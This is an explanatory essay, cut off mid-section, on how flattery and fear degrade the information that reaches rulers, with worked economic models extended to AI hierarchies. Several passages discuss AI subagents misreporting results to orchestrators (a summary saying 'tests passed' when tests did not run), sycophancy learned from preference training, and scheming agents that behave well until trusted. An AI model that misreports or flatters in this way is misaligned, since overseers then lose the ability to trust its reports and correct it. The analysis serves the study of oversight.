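# Flattering entourages and the degraded information that reaches autocrats, in human and AI hierarchies

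## What the information problem is, and its three versions

The information problem is that powerful decision-makers tend to receive less accurate reports because those who report to them depend on their approval. Economists and political scientists have studied it mainly in dictatorships, where a ruler can dismiss, imprison or kill whoever brings bad news. A similar problem may arise when AI systems report to other AI systems, or when people check the work of an AI more capable than they are.

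A standard example is the last public speech of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania. At noon on 21 December 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in central Bucharest to condemn the unrest in the western city of Timişoara, where his forces had been shooting protesters. Hall (2009), in *21 decembrie 1989*, a chapter of a doctoral dissertation on the revolution, recounts that almost 100,000 workers from the capital's big factories stood below him. Organisers had told people where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing, according to *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989*, in the online teaching archive Making the History of 1989. Ceauşescu had some reason to expect cheers, because tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square in August 1968 when he denounced the Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia. This time a commotion stopped him mid-sentence after a few minutes,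 and a national audience heard screams and shouts of "Timişoara!" and "Down with Ceauşescu!" before the live broadcast cut out. When it resumed about three minutes later, he announced a rise in the minimum wage and in pensions. Romanian television showed the speech again that evening with cheering dubbed over the noise, and within four days Ceauşescu and his wife Elena were dead.

The scene is a less clear example of the information problem than its fame suggests. Ceauşescu knew that Timişoara was serious. *Report says Ceausescu ordered shooting* (Warrick, 1990) describes the transcript of a conference call on 17 December in which he told his generals to shoot without warning and threatened anyone who disobeyed. But he seems to have misjudged the mood of the capital. According to *New Evidence on the 1989 Crisis in Romania* (Munteanu, 2001), he demanded the rally himself on 20 December, when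 he returned from Iran. Hall thinks it highly likely that the party's leading committee did not dare contradict him, but he infers this from the committee's usual docility and cites no adviser who held back an objection. Accounts also disagree over whether shouting, a firecracker or tear gas set off the crowd's panic, so some of what Ceauşescu heard may have been fright.

At about one o'clock that night, Vasile Milea, the defence minister, and Iulian Vlad, the head of the Securitate (the secret police), told Ceauşescu that the city centre was clear of demonstrators. Vlad later testified to a Romanian Senate commission that he had proposed arresting Ceauşescu and that Milea had wept in the corridor (Scurtu 2010, *The Romanian Revolution of December 1989*). By 1993 Vlad had an obvious interest in saying so. If he told the truth, Ceauşescu received an accurate report about the streets but none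 about the two men on whom his survival depended.

### The history of the idea

The complaint is at least as old as the fourth century BC. In Xenophon's dialogue *Hiero*, printed in *Scripta minora*, the poet Simonides supposes that a tyrant must enjoy his courtiers' constant praise. Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, replies that he takes no pleasure in their silence when he knows they all think ill of him, nor in praise that sounds like flattery. Later he says that despots recognise brave, wise and upright men as easily as anyone does, but fear that the brave will strike for freedom, that the wise will plot and that the people will want the upright as leaders. Once despots have got rid of such men, they are left with only the unrighteous, the vicious and the servile as advisers.

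Hiero is uninformed but not deceived, because he discounts the praise and has little else to go on. Ceauşescu, if the usual reading is right, believed what the crowds in the squares had been telling him for years. A ruler who distrusts everything he hears may hesitate or lash out at random, while one who trusts it will act confidently on a false picture.

The modern name, the "dictator's dilemma", comes from the economist Ronald Wintrobe's 1998 book on the political economy of dictatorship. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012 in its online edition), he argued that a dictator can use force and money to get displays of devotion, but not to find out whether the devotion is real. His example is Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else and entered musical contests while emperor. It is hard to see how Nero could have learned from a prize whether he played well. Wintrobe concluded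 that the more subjects fear a ruler, the less he knows of what they think, and so the more reason he has to be afraid.

Later writers have used "dictator's dilemma" more loosely. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024), a mathematician's model of advisers who deceive a ruler, applies the term to the predicament of a dictator who never learns the true state of his country. The narrower sense is more useful because a ruler can be badly informed and still safe. Repression hides discontent, but it also makes discontent easier to crush. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) builds on this point in a formal version of Wintrobe's claim. Below, "dictator's dilemma" means Wintrobe's claim about security, and "information problem" means the loss of accuracy.

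Another economist, Timur Kuran, called what the subjects are doing preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view they don't hold because expressing their true view would have bad consequences for them. This explains how a ruler with honest ministers could still be misinformed. A minister who accurately reports what factory workers tell him also passes on their falsehoods, and if he slants the report a little himself, the ruler gets his distortions on top of theirs.

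This is puzzling because none of it is in the ruler's interest. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of research on how dictatorships work, Egorov and Sonin (2024) point out that to keep power, even the most personalist dictator needs to know what his subjects want. Yet they write that dictators, almost as a rule, end up in an "informational vacuum" among loyal and incompetent subordinates.

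### Five parts of the failure

The story usually arrives whole, as a moral about tyrants. It is easier to test in pieces:

1. The reporter knows something the superior does not. A provincial official has seen the harvest and the ruler has not.
2. The superior controls the reporter's fate, through promotion, dismissal, prison or worse.
3. The reporter anticipates the reaction and shades the report. Nobody has to order a lie. Leaving out one bad figure may be enough.
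4. The superior cannot cheaply check. Finding the truth would mean sending inspectors, who also depend on him, or going to look for himself.
5. The superior removes honest reporters, so that the next reports are worse.

Any of these can be missing. Officials under threat sometimes tell the truth anyway. A ruler who can count the grain himself is unlikely to be misled by a minister who inflates the figure. And a ruler may remove people for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Xenophon's tyrant gets rid of capable men because they could overthrow him. This is an early statement of the loyalty-competence trade-off, the choice a ruler faces when better-informed subordinates are also better placed to betray him. Reports get worse whether a ruler removes people for their honesty or their ability, but the remedy would differ, because promising never to punish bad news would not stop a ruler from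 removing people whose ability he fears.

Putkaradze also describes how reports can stay bad without anybody being removed. If the country has fallen short of the ruler's plan by *v* and the adviser conceals *e* of that shortfall, the ruler sees only *v* − *e* and corrects in proportion to what he sees. Suppose the harvest is 20 percent below plan and the minister admits to 5 percent. The ruler then makes a quarter of the correction he would have made had he known the truth. If the true shortfall is still 20 percent a year later and the minister reports it honestly, the ruler sees a sudden drop of 15 points. The minister would have to invent a reason for the drop, confess to last year's lie or take the blame for incompetence, so he goes on lying.

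For these reasons, Putkaradze assumes through most of his model that deception never decreases. He allows an exception when the shortfall is small, because a careful adviser can then restore some of the truth and pass the change off as ordinary fluctuation. The reasoning is persuasive, but this is still an assumption, and a single documented case of a minister who admitted his deception and kept his post would count against it as a general rule.

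### The two AI versions

The AI systems at issue are mostly built on large language models, programs that learn from a great deal of text and produce text in reply. An agent is such a model equipped with tools to search, run code or edit files, and it works through a task in many steps. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and uses their reports to reach a decision or answer. Often the same underlying model fills every role and only the instructions differ. If a company wants to know whether a piece of software is safe to adopt, the orchestrator might tell one subagent to read the code, another to search for known faults and a third to run the tests. Each subagent produces pages of intermediate work, which the orchestrator typically does not read, and sends back a few paragraphs. If half the tests would not run but the summary reads "tests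 passed", the orchestrator is in much the same position as a ruler given a false harvest figure.

When a program slants a report, the usual suspected cause is preference training, which trains a model to produce the answers that human or AI raters score highest. In a common form, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted scores. Raters may reward an answer because it is right or because it agrees with them, and unless they check whether it is right, the data don't distinguish the two reasons. One possible result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever it addresses even when that makes its answer less accurate. Experiments are needed to show how far sycophancy carries over into reports between agents.

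An overseer is a person charged with checking, approving or correcting what an AI system does. Examples are a programmer who approves each command before a coding agent runs it and a radiologist who confirms or overrules a program's reading of a scan. An overseer's approval is a report, because a hospital, a software company or a regulator relies on it as evidence that somebody looked and found nothing wrong. If the radiologist had doubts and signed anyway, everyone who relies on that approval is worse informed than they think.

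Here a powerful AI holds the ruler's place and people act as its courtiers, even though the overseer is formally in charge. This can happen even if the AI can't punish anyone. It may be enough that the AI is usually right, that the institution has come to depend on it, and that anyone who objects has to delay the work and explain why. In preference training the roles are the usual ones, with the human rater as ruler and the model as courtier. The same model can therefore be the flatterer or the one being flattered, depending on who is judging whom.

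For the analogy with autocracy to hold in full, each of the five parts needs a counterpart.

| Part of the failure | Subagents and an orchestrator | Overseers and a powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | The subagent has read files or run tests that the orchestrator has not | The overseer has noticed an error, or knows facts missing from the AI's input |
| Control over fate | The orchestrator can reject the work or stop the subagent, and earlier training rewarded answers that pleased | The AI, or the institution that relies on it, affects the overseer's workload, standing or job |
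| Shading | The report leans towards what the orchestrator seems to expect | The overseer approves, or softens an objection |
| Costly checking | The orchestrator would have to redo the work | Nobody can easily tell a considered approval from a rubber stamp |
| Removal | Developers drop subagents whose reports score badly | Employers replace overseers who object often |

Control over fate and removal look weakest in both columns. A subagent often stops running when its task is done and has no career to protect, so anything like a courtier's fear would have to be a habit left over from training. Most overseers today answer to human employers, and if they fear anyone, they fear those employers.

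### Flattery, fear, error and deference

A report can wrongly agree with a superior for reasons that have nothing to do with power. Suppose a director believes his bridge is sound, and an inspector whose instruments indicate a crack reports that it is sound. She may be flattering him in the hope of promotion, or she may be afraid because the last inspector to find a crack lost his post. She may have misread the instrument, which is an honest error. Or she may know that the director has a newer, more precise survey and rightly trust it over her own reading, which is justified deference. The director receives the same report in all four cases. A yes-man, as used here, is a subordinate who reports what the superior is expected to believe rather than what the subordinate has found, whether out of hope or fear.

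Making reports anonymous or changing the stakes can help tell the cases apart, because either should weaken flattery and fear but not honest error. Honest errors also tend to fall on both sides of the truth, while shaded reports lean towards the superior's opinion. Psychologists make a related distinction between normative conformity, which is agreeing to avoid conflict, and informational conformity, which is agreeing because the other party may know better. Informational conformity raises accuracy when the superior is the better judge. This makes oversight of a capable AI hard to assess, because an overseer who accepts its answer may be doing the sensible thing. The overseer may also be showing automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without the checking one would give a person's.

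Even justified deference can spoil a report. The inspector may be right to change her mind, but if she reports the director's view instead of her own reading, he may count his own opinion as a second, independent finding.

A distorted report also doesn't always produce a distorted decision. Hiero, for example, would have discounted the praise. Better reports might not have helped Ceauşescu much, either. He had heard how serious Timişoara was, and in the same call he blamed it on a plot prepared by "imperialist circles from the east and west".

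### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a set of motives is enough to produce false reports, and under what conditions, but they cannot show that any real court worked that way. Egorov and Sonin warn against mistaking a game between one dictator and one subordinate for a description of a dictatorship. Archives provide the closest record of what reached a ruler's desk, but they contain little about what people chose not to write down, and testimony given after a regime has fallen, like General Vlad's, often serves the witness's interests. Data across many countries can show whether false figures or weak advisers are more common in general where power is unchecked, though countries differ in so many other ways that cause is hard to establish. Experiments on people can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, but the stakes are far below prison or death.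 Researchers can run an experiment on AI agents thousands of times and change a single line of the instructions, but the result applies only to the models and set-ups tested, and a changed answer does not reveal a motive. Field records of people working with AI cover decisions with real stakes, but they often don't show what the overseer would have concluded alone, which is needed to distinguish automation bias from good sense.

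## Theory: why subordinates report what their superior wants to hear

Courtiers who fear for their lives have reason to shade what they say, but reports can be distorted even when the subordinate isn't afraid and the ruler isn't vain. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a superior who wants the truth and a subordinate who has no interest in deceiving her. The report still leans towards her opinion because of how the firm pays for work that it cannot check.

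### Paying for agreement

A firm might want to know how many units of a new product it will sell. A worker can survey customers carefully or carelessly, and careful work takes effort that his boss can't observe. If she pays him a flat wage, he may guess. She would like to pay him for being right, but nobody will know the true figure in time. She has only a rough estimate of her own, so she pays him a bonus if his report comes close to it. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes the reward in Prendergast's model this way.

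This works well as long as the worker knows nothing about her estimate. Both have noisy readings of the same true figure, so the more accurate his is, the closer it tends to be to hers. If her estimate has an error variance (average squared error) of 1, and careful work cuts his from 4 to 1, the variance of the gap between them falls from 5 to 2. He earns the bonus more often if he works hard, and he does best by reporting what he found.

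Once the subordinate picks up a hint of what his superior thinks, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, he reports his best prediction of her estimate, because his bonus still depends on how close he comes to it. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that he may even put his effort into finding out her opinion instead of surveying customers.

Prendergast concluded that the desire to conform comes from the firm's need to make people work. A firm may therefore do better by giving up incentive pay and accepting some idleness in return for honesty. Prendergast also expected conformity to make decisions more centralised. If that is right, centralised power may be partly a result of bad reports as well as a cause of them.

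### A worked example

Suppose the worker's survey indicates 10 and the hint suggests that the boss believes 20. His survey and her estimate each contain an error, and the hint contains a further error about her estimate. All three errors have a variance of 1 (only the ratios matter), and nobody had an opinion beforehand.

To estimate the truth, he should weight each source by one over its variance. His survey has a variance of 1. The hint is two steps from the truth, because it contains the boss's error as well as its own, so it has a variance of 2 and gets half the weight:

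(1 × 10 + ½ × 20) ÷ 1½ = 13.3

To predict the boss's estimate, he has to reverse the weights. The hint is now one step away and his survey is two:

(½ × 10 + 1 × 20) ÷ 1½ = 16.7

He found 10, believes 13.3 and reports 16.7.

Now suppose the boss's estimate really is 20. If she treats the report as an independent survey, she averages the two numbers and gets 18.3, whereas his raw finding would have brought her down to 15. The disagreement that should have worried her has also shrunk from 10 to 3.3, so she mistakes the influence of her own opinion for confirmation. Even his sincere belief of 13.3 would have misled her a little, because it already partly reflects her view.

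A shrewder boss would correct for this. If she knew exactly what hint he had heard, she could work back from 16.7 to 10. Usually she knows only her own estimate, not how he misread it. The best she can do is triple his report and subtract twice her estimate, which leaves his finding plus twice the error in the hint. Like Hiero, she isn't deceived, but this figure has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so she gets only a fifth of the information his survey would have given her if he had simply told her the result.

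### Can a better contract restore honesty?

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, will get a worker to work hard and report truthfully, without a trade-off between the two and at no loss to the firm.

The sales example suggests how this could work. The boss asks the worker what he found and also what he has heard about her view. She promises to put both answers into the second formula above and to pay him if the result comes close to her estimate. He no longer needs to adjust his finding toward what he has heard of her view, because the formula already makes that adjustment, and she learns that the survey result was 10.

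But he gains nothing by being honest, either. If he claims that he found 16.7 and heard 16.7, the formula gives the same result, so he gets the same pay. No bonus tied to her estimate can solve this in the example, because a worker who really found 16.7 and heard 16.7 would have the same expectations about her estimate as one who found 10 and heard 20. Since he expects the same pay either way, a slight worry about contradicting her would be enough to make him lie.

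The boss must also settle on her own estimate before she reads the subordinate's report, and keep her promise afterwards. A firm can put the promise in writing, and a court can sometimes enforce it, but nobody can stop a dictator from punishing an unwelcome finding, whatever he promised. Ewerhart and Schmitz's reply is therefore a stronger objection to Prendergast's claim about firms than to its extension to autocrats.

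The economist Walter Block objects in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001) that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face little or no such pressure. Bankruptcy can come long after the false report, so this pressure may not help much when a boss needs an honest figure today. If Block is right, though, the information problem should be worse in states than in firms.

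### Superiors who are already sure

On Prendergast's account, a boss should hide her opinion for as long as possible. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that their own bosses will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. Rulers have even less chance of hiding their views, because they govern by announcing them.

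A leader's known opinions distort reports further when the subordinate wants to keep his post. *Ignorance is bliss* (Sun 2019) models a leader who picks a project and an official who tries it out and reports back. Bad news could mean that the project is poor or that the official is incompetent. Say 60 percent of officials are competent and always see whether a project is failing, while the rest see good or bad signs at random. If the leader chose the project blindly, with even odds that it was poor, she learns nothing about the official from bad news, and he is still 60 percent likely to be competent. If she was 90 percent sure the project was good, she would expect bad news from a competent official only one time in ten, and from an incompetent one half the time. After bad news, the probability that this official is competent drops to 23 percent.

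The official is better off keeping quiet even though the leader has reasoned correctly. Sun concludes that a leader can sometimes do better by not studying the options in advance, because although she will choose worse projects, she will hear sooner when one is failing.

Concern for reputation can also lead subordinates to defy a superior. *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by Kim and Ryu, describes people who disobey instructions so that others will think they are capable, which can happen when only they know how good their information is. Such defiance seems more likely to impress a superior who hasn't made up her mind.

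### Shared denial

Prendergast's worker knowingly slants his report, whereas people in *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) can mislead themselves without lying to anyone. Everyone in an organisation sees the same warning signs, and each person either takes them in or explains them away. Explaining them away is tempting because people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and suffer when they expect a bad one, but it keeps them working on something they should drop.

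Denial spreads when people's mistakes harm others. Suppose a worker on a doomed project will lose 2 if he carries on and a further 8 if all his colleagues do. If they accept the bad news and stop, he can accept it too, because he will also stop and lose nothing. If they carry on, accepting the news means expecting a loss of 8 that he can't prevent, so he has a stronger motive to deny it. If he denies it, he carries on too, which adds to his colleagues' losses and strengthens their own motive for denial. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". In a hierarchy, managers' decisions usually affect workers more than the reverse, so both denial and realism spread mainly downwards.

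The model shows how a false report can be sincere. An official who has come to share his ruler's optimism believes the false picture he sends up, so neither anonymity nor a promise of safety will change what he writes. The model isn't strictly a theory of reporting, though, because nobody in it has private information to pass upwards.

Bénabou cites some evidence that insiders do believe such things. Before the financial crisis of 2008, mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak of the market, and they were slower to sell when prices began to fall. They staked their own money, so their false belief was probably sincere. But the purchases don't show that they got the belief from their superiors.

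On this account, organisations have good reason to protect dissenters in advance, for example with whistle-blower rules, because everybody may prefer to silence the messenger once the bad news arrives.

### Several layers

Most rulers hear from ministers, who hear from governors, who hear from district officials. In the earlier example, the harvest was 20 percent below plan. If officials at five successive levels each report 80 percent of the shortfall they know about, the reported shortfall falls to 16 percent, then 12.8, 10.2, 8.2 and finally 6.6. The ruler learns of only about a third of the actual shortfall, although each official hid just a fifth of what he knew.

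Honest errors partly cancel, so they accumulate more slowly than distortions in the same direction. Five independent errors of about 2 points each, as likely to be high as low, typically add up to about 4.5 points, whereas five 2-point distortions add up to 10.

A ruler who knew what share of the bad news each official passes on could work out the true figure, but a small error in estimating that share becomes a large error after five levels. If a single official reports a harvest shortfall of 5 percent, the true figure is 5.6 percent if he passes on nine-tenths of the bad news and 7.1 percent if he passes on seven-tenths. With five such officials in a chain, the same report could mean 8.5 percent or 30 percent, so the ruler may be unable to tell a lean year from a famine.

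The original information is lost even faster when everyone shades their report toward the same known opinion. In the sales example, suppose a second manager has heard the same hint of 20 and treats the 16.7 he receives as his own finding. He would report 18.9. A third manager who did the same with 18.9 would report 19.6, which barely reflects the original 10.

Sending inspectors may not help. *Favoritism in Organizations*, by Prendergast and Topel, lists the creation of yes-men among the problems of monitoring supervisors' decisions directly. Overcoming Bias adds that a higher boss may not want to expose a foolish manager he hired or promoted.

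### Can a listener see through flattery?

A superior might hope to protect herself by reasoning carefully about what she hears. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how much protection careful reasoning gives. They wanted to explain why some people become certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with AI chatbots, but they suggest that their approach may also apply to yes-men and their superiors.

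A simulated listener starts undecided between two claims, one of which is true. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, choosing each claim with probability equal to her current confidence in it. An adviser looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial adviser picks at random and reports accurately. A flatterer tells her whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may invent it. He doesn't know which claim is true and isn't trying to convince her of either. The researchers varied the share of flattering replies from none to all, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted how often the listener became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim.

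They began with a listener who updated her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, but assumed the adviser was impartial. With no flattery, she almost never became certain of the falsehood. She did so significantly more often when only a tenth of the replies were flattering, and half the time when all of them were.

Forbidding the adviser to invent evidence lowered the rate, but not to that of an impartial adviser. If the listener has just stated the false claim, a truthful flatterer can support it whenever at least one of his two pieces of evidence points that way, which is 64 percent of the time. A listener who thinks he picks at random expects support for a true claim 60 percent of the time and for a false one 40 percent of the time, so support 64 percent of the time makes the false claim look true to her.

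Next the researchers warned the listener how a flatterer chooses his replies, but left her to estimate how often this adviser flattered as she went along. She did much better, but the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline when between 10 and 50 percent of the replies were flattering. Above 50 percent it declined, because constant agreement gave the flatterer away. She found truthful flattery harder to detect, and its effect stayed above the baseline at every setting from 20 percent upwards.

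The paper's title makes the danger to a warned listener sound greater than it is. By Bayes' rule, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible, she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. Heavy flattery instead keeps her from learning the truth, because she learns to ignore the adviser and her confidence stays close to 50 percent. In the model, the adviser is her only source. A ruler would do better with one informant who didn't depend on him, if he could find one.

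### Which assumptions hold for AI

Preference training can resemble Prendergast's payment rule. A rater who can't check an answer and scores it against his own belief is in the boss's position. If he believes the sales figure is 20, he will prefer an answer of 16.7 to one of 10. Chandra and colleagues also trace sycophancy to such ratings.

An AI model can pick up hints of a user's opinion more easily than an employee can pick up a manager's, because users often write their opinions into their questions. Raters who compare two answers also set up a contest, in effect, and Nyman and Cummins show in *Yes Men in Tournaments* that competition can lead employees to agree too much with preconceived notions.

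The parallel doesn't hold when a rater can check the answer. A rater who runs the code or works out the sum won't reward flattery. A model trained on both checkable and uncheckable questions should therefore be more sycophantic about forecasts and disputed judgements than about arithmetic, provided it can tell the two kinds apart.

Effort matters less for a model than for a worker. The boss in Prendergast's theory offers a bonus to make someone work, and she can avoid flattery by withdrawing it. A developer uses raters' scores to teach the model what a good answer is, and would lose that part of the training without them. It may be more practical to collect scores only on questions that raters can check, or from raters whose opinions don't appear in the question.

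*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) makes the fullest argument about orchestrators and subagents. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates a task to another who knows more about it and may want something different. The knowledge gap between an orchestrator and its subagents is hard to close. The orchestrator could request everything its subagents have read and written, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose information in long inputs. Reading it all would also defeat the purpose of delegating.

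Rauba and colleagues distinguish hidden action, such as a subagent skipping a test, from hidden information about the kind of agent it is, such as one that behaves well only until people trust it. They illustrate hidden action with a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. At a fixed wage he shirks, and she expects to make $1,000. With a bonus for a good find he works hard, and she expects to make about $1,433 after paying him. The bonus works only if the owner can see the gold. An orchestrator that wants to know whether a piece of software is safe often has no comparable result to check, and if it accepts whichever reports match its expectations, it rewards agreement again.

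The analogy is weakest on incentives, since a subagent has no wage or career. Rauba and colleagues admit that a contract is ill-defined for language models, and suggest that the nearest equivalent may be a model's release to the public. They defend the assumption that agents are self-interested by pointing out that developers train these models to optimise an objective. But a model trained with rewards need not pursue any reward when it is later put to work. If a subagent slants its reports only out of a habit left over from training, the orchestrator can't change that by offering better terms.

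A superior can control the hints it gives about the answer it expects. Telling a subordinate to "find out whether this software is safe" reveals much less than telling it to "confirm that this software is safe."

Rauba and colleagues also concentrate on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, but a much smaller conflict of interest can also distort what a superior hears. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the principal's preferences except that he ignores what she would gain by rejecting every project on offer. He still steers her towards projects that look good, even when both of them would be better off with another. A subagent might do the same if training that rewarded finished tasks had biased it towards recommending something.

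The human overseer of a powerful AI fits the economic models better than a subagent does, because she has a salary and a reputation. If a hospital judges radiologists by how often they agree with a program, it gives them a reason to agree even when they think the program is wrong. If the hospital is 90 percent sure that the program is right, then by Sun's reasoning a radiologist who objects will look incompetent. Where biopsies later reveal the correct diagnosis, the hospital could judge both the radiologist and the program on accuracy instead.

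## Theory: why rulers remove their best-informed advisers

In most of the models so far, the superior cannot choose who reports to her. A ruler usually can, and Xenophon's tyrant used that power to get rid of capable men because he feared them. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this fear formally in their 2011 article "Dictators and Their Viziers". Summarising the model in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin wrote that dictators generally prefer less competent subordinates because competent ones notice a leader's weakness sooner and change sides. He called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

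A newer version of the model follows rulers and their successors over many years. *A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023), a working paper that was not peer reviewed, introduced this version, and *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) revised it. The adviser can now miss a real threat or raise a false alarm, whereas in the 2011 model he never raised a false alarm because he always knew when the ruler was safe.

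### The price of betrayal

A ruler faces a challenger and doesn't know whether she is vulnerable. She can take a safe course, such as bringing troops home to guard the capital, which costs her something but keeps her in power whatever the truth is. Or she can carry on as usual, which costs nothing but means losing power if she is in fact vulnerable. She would like to pay for safety only when she needs it, so she appoints an adviser to find out. Five quantities determine whether he tells her the truth:

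- *q* is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable.
- *θ* (theta) is the adviser's competence, meaning the chance that he reads the situation correctly. It runs from ½, which is no better than tossing a coin, to 1, which is certainty.
- *w* is his wage if the ruler survives and he reported honestly.
- *π* is his punishment if the ruler survives and he lied.
- *R* is the reward he would get from the opposition if it won. He knows how large it is, but the ruler knows only how such rewards vary from one adviser to another.

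An adviser who sees no danger says so, because a lie would gain him nothing. One who sees danger has a choice. If he warns the ruler, she takes the safe course, survives and pays him *w*. If he tells her that all is well, she carries on as usual. She then falls if he read the situation correctly, and the opposition pays him *R*. If he misread it, she survives, finds out what he had seen and punishes him. He lies if *R* is greater than

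R* = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) ÷ (qθ)] × (w + π)

The term in square brackets is the odds that the danger he sees is a false alarm. If he lies after seeing a false alarm, he loses his wage and is punished, so the formula multiplies those odds by *w* + *π*. R* is therefore his honest wage plus compensation for the risk of getting caught.

A competent adviser will lie for a lower price because his competence removes most of the risk. When he sees danger, he can be almost certain that his lie will bring the ruler down and that she won't be around to punish him, whereas a less competent adviser may well be mistaken about the danger and be punished for lying.

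### A worked example

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 30 percent of the time (*q* = 0.3), the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. Rewards from the opposition follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most are small and a few are large. The chance that a reward exceeds *x* is e^−x, where e is about 2.718.

When an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time sees danger, the odds that it is a false alarm are 0.14 to 0.24, or 0.58. His price is therefore 1 + 0.58 × 5 = 3.92, and only 2 percent of rewards are that large. For an adviser who is right 99 percent of the time, the odds of a false alarm are 0.024 and the price is 1.12, which a third of rewards exceed.

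The ruler falls when she is vulnerable and her adviser tells her she isn't, either because he is mistaken or because he is lying. With the duller adviser, she falls 6.5 percent of the time, with 6.0 points due to honest mistakes and 0.5 to lies. With the sharper adviser, she falls 10.0 percent of the time, with 9.7 points due to lies. If the sharper adviser never lied, the ruler would fall only 0.3 percent of the time.

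The duller adviser has a drawback too. He raises many false alarms, so the ruler takes the safe course 37 percent of the time with him, compared with 20 percent with his rival. Her expected loss is the chance of falling multiplied by her stakes (the difference to her between winning and losing), plus the chance of taking the safe course multiplied by the loss from taking it, which is 1 here.

| Adviser's competence (θ) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
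|---|---|---|---|
| Price of betrayal (R*) | 3.92 | 2.30 | 1.12 |
| Chance that he hides a danger he has seen | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Chance that the ruler falls | 6.5% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Chance that she takes the safe course | 37% | 31% | 20% |
| Her expected loss if her stakes are 4 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Her expected loss if her stakes are 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

A ruler choosing between the first adviser and the last prefers the better one if she stands to lose 4 and the duller one if she stands to lose 6.7. Her preference switches at about 4.75.

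But the ruler falls less often and pays for safety less often in the middle column than in the first, so she would not hire the 80 percent adviser if a 90 percent one were available. With a free choice, she would pick a competence of about 0.92 when her stakes are 4 and about 0.90 when they are 6.7. Egorov and Sonin prove that higher stakes lead a ruler to choose a less competent adviser, but their proof doesn't establish how much less. With these numbers, the ruler avoids the very best-informed people but otherwise gives up little.

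Under the formula, terror also seems a poor way to control a well-informed adviser. If the punishment doubles, the 99 percent adviser still hides a danger 30 percent of the time, down from 33 percent, because he hardly expects to be punished. Doubling his wage reduces the figure to 12 percent. Egorov and Sonin treat the wage and the punishment as fixed, so their ruler can't buy loyalty by raising the wage. They mention a rival model, by McMahon and Slantchev, in which the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by underfunding him.

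The loyal adviser in this model almost always tells the ruler what he thinks he has seen, unlike a yes-man, but he is often mistaken. The clever adviser is the one who lies. He brings her the same welcome news as a flatterer, but he does it to destroy her. A ruler who replaces her clever advisers therefore exchanges deliberate deception for honest mistakes. Inviting frank criticism wouldn't help her much after that, because her remaining advisers know less.

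### How repression raises the stakes

What a ruler risks by losing power depends partly on how she treated earlier rivals. In Egorov and Sonin's model, whoever wins a struggle for power decides whether to execute the loser. A surviving rival will challenge again, while an execution may bring a period without a challenger. But an execution also gives the winner a permanent reputation for killing. Anyone who later overthrows her will expect to be killed if she returns to power, and so has good reason to kill her first.

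Once a ruler has this reputation, it can't get any worse, and she has no reason to spare the next rival. She also knows that she will be killed if she is defeated, so she chooses a less competent adviser than she would if she expected her successor to let her live.

The killing can begin even if no ruler is cruel. If all rulers expect their successors to kill them whatever they do, mercy doesn't protect them, and each does best by killing. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently, and it always exists in the model. Sometimes there is also a peaceful equilibrium, in which winners spare losers who have killed nobody. Politicians can then lose power and return to it, as in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once.

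The worse execution is compared with losing office, the easier peace is to sustain, because a reputation for killing is then more damaging. Peace is also easier to sustain when repression does little to deter challengers. Where repression works well, rulers end up with worse advisers, because a ruler who can expect years without a challenger has more to lose.

In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov describes a loop in which bad advice causes problems, the problems make the leader more paranoid and repressive, and the circle around him shrinks further. He adds that regular changes of leader can reset the process, as they did in China when presidents left after about ten years.

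The formal model supports only part of this. Repression raises the stakes, and higher stakes lead to less competent advisers. But the adviser's competence drops only once, when the ruler first acquires a reputation for killing. The ruler keeps killing because her reputation is already ruined, and would do so even with excellent advice. In an earlier model by Egorov and Sonin (2015), repression can become more likely over several periods, but the odds of winning a struggle are fixed in advance, so the quality of advice makes no difference. Such regimes may well decline gradually, but neither model derives that decline from worsening advice.

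### Which mistakes become more common

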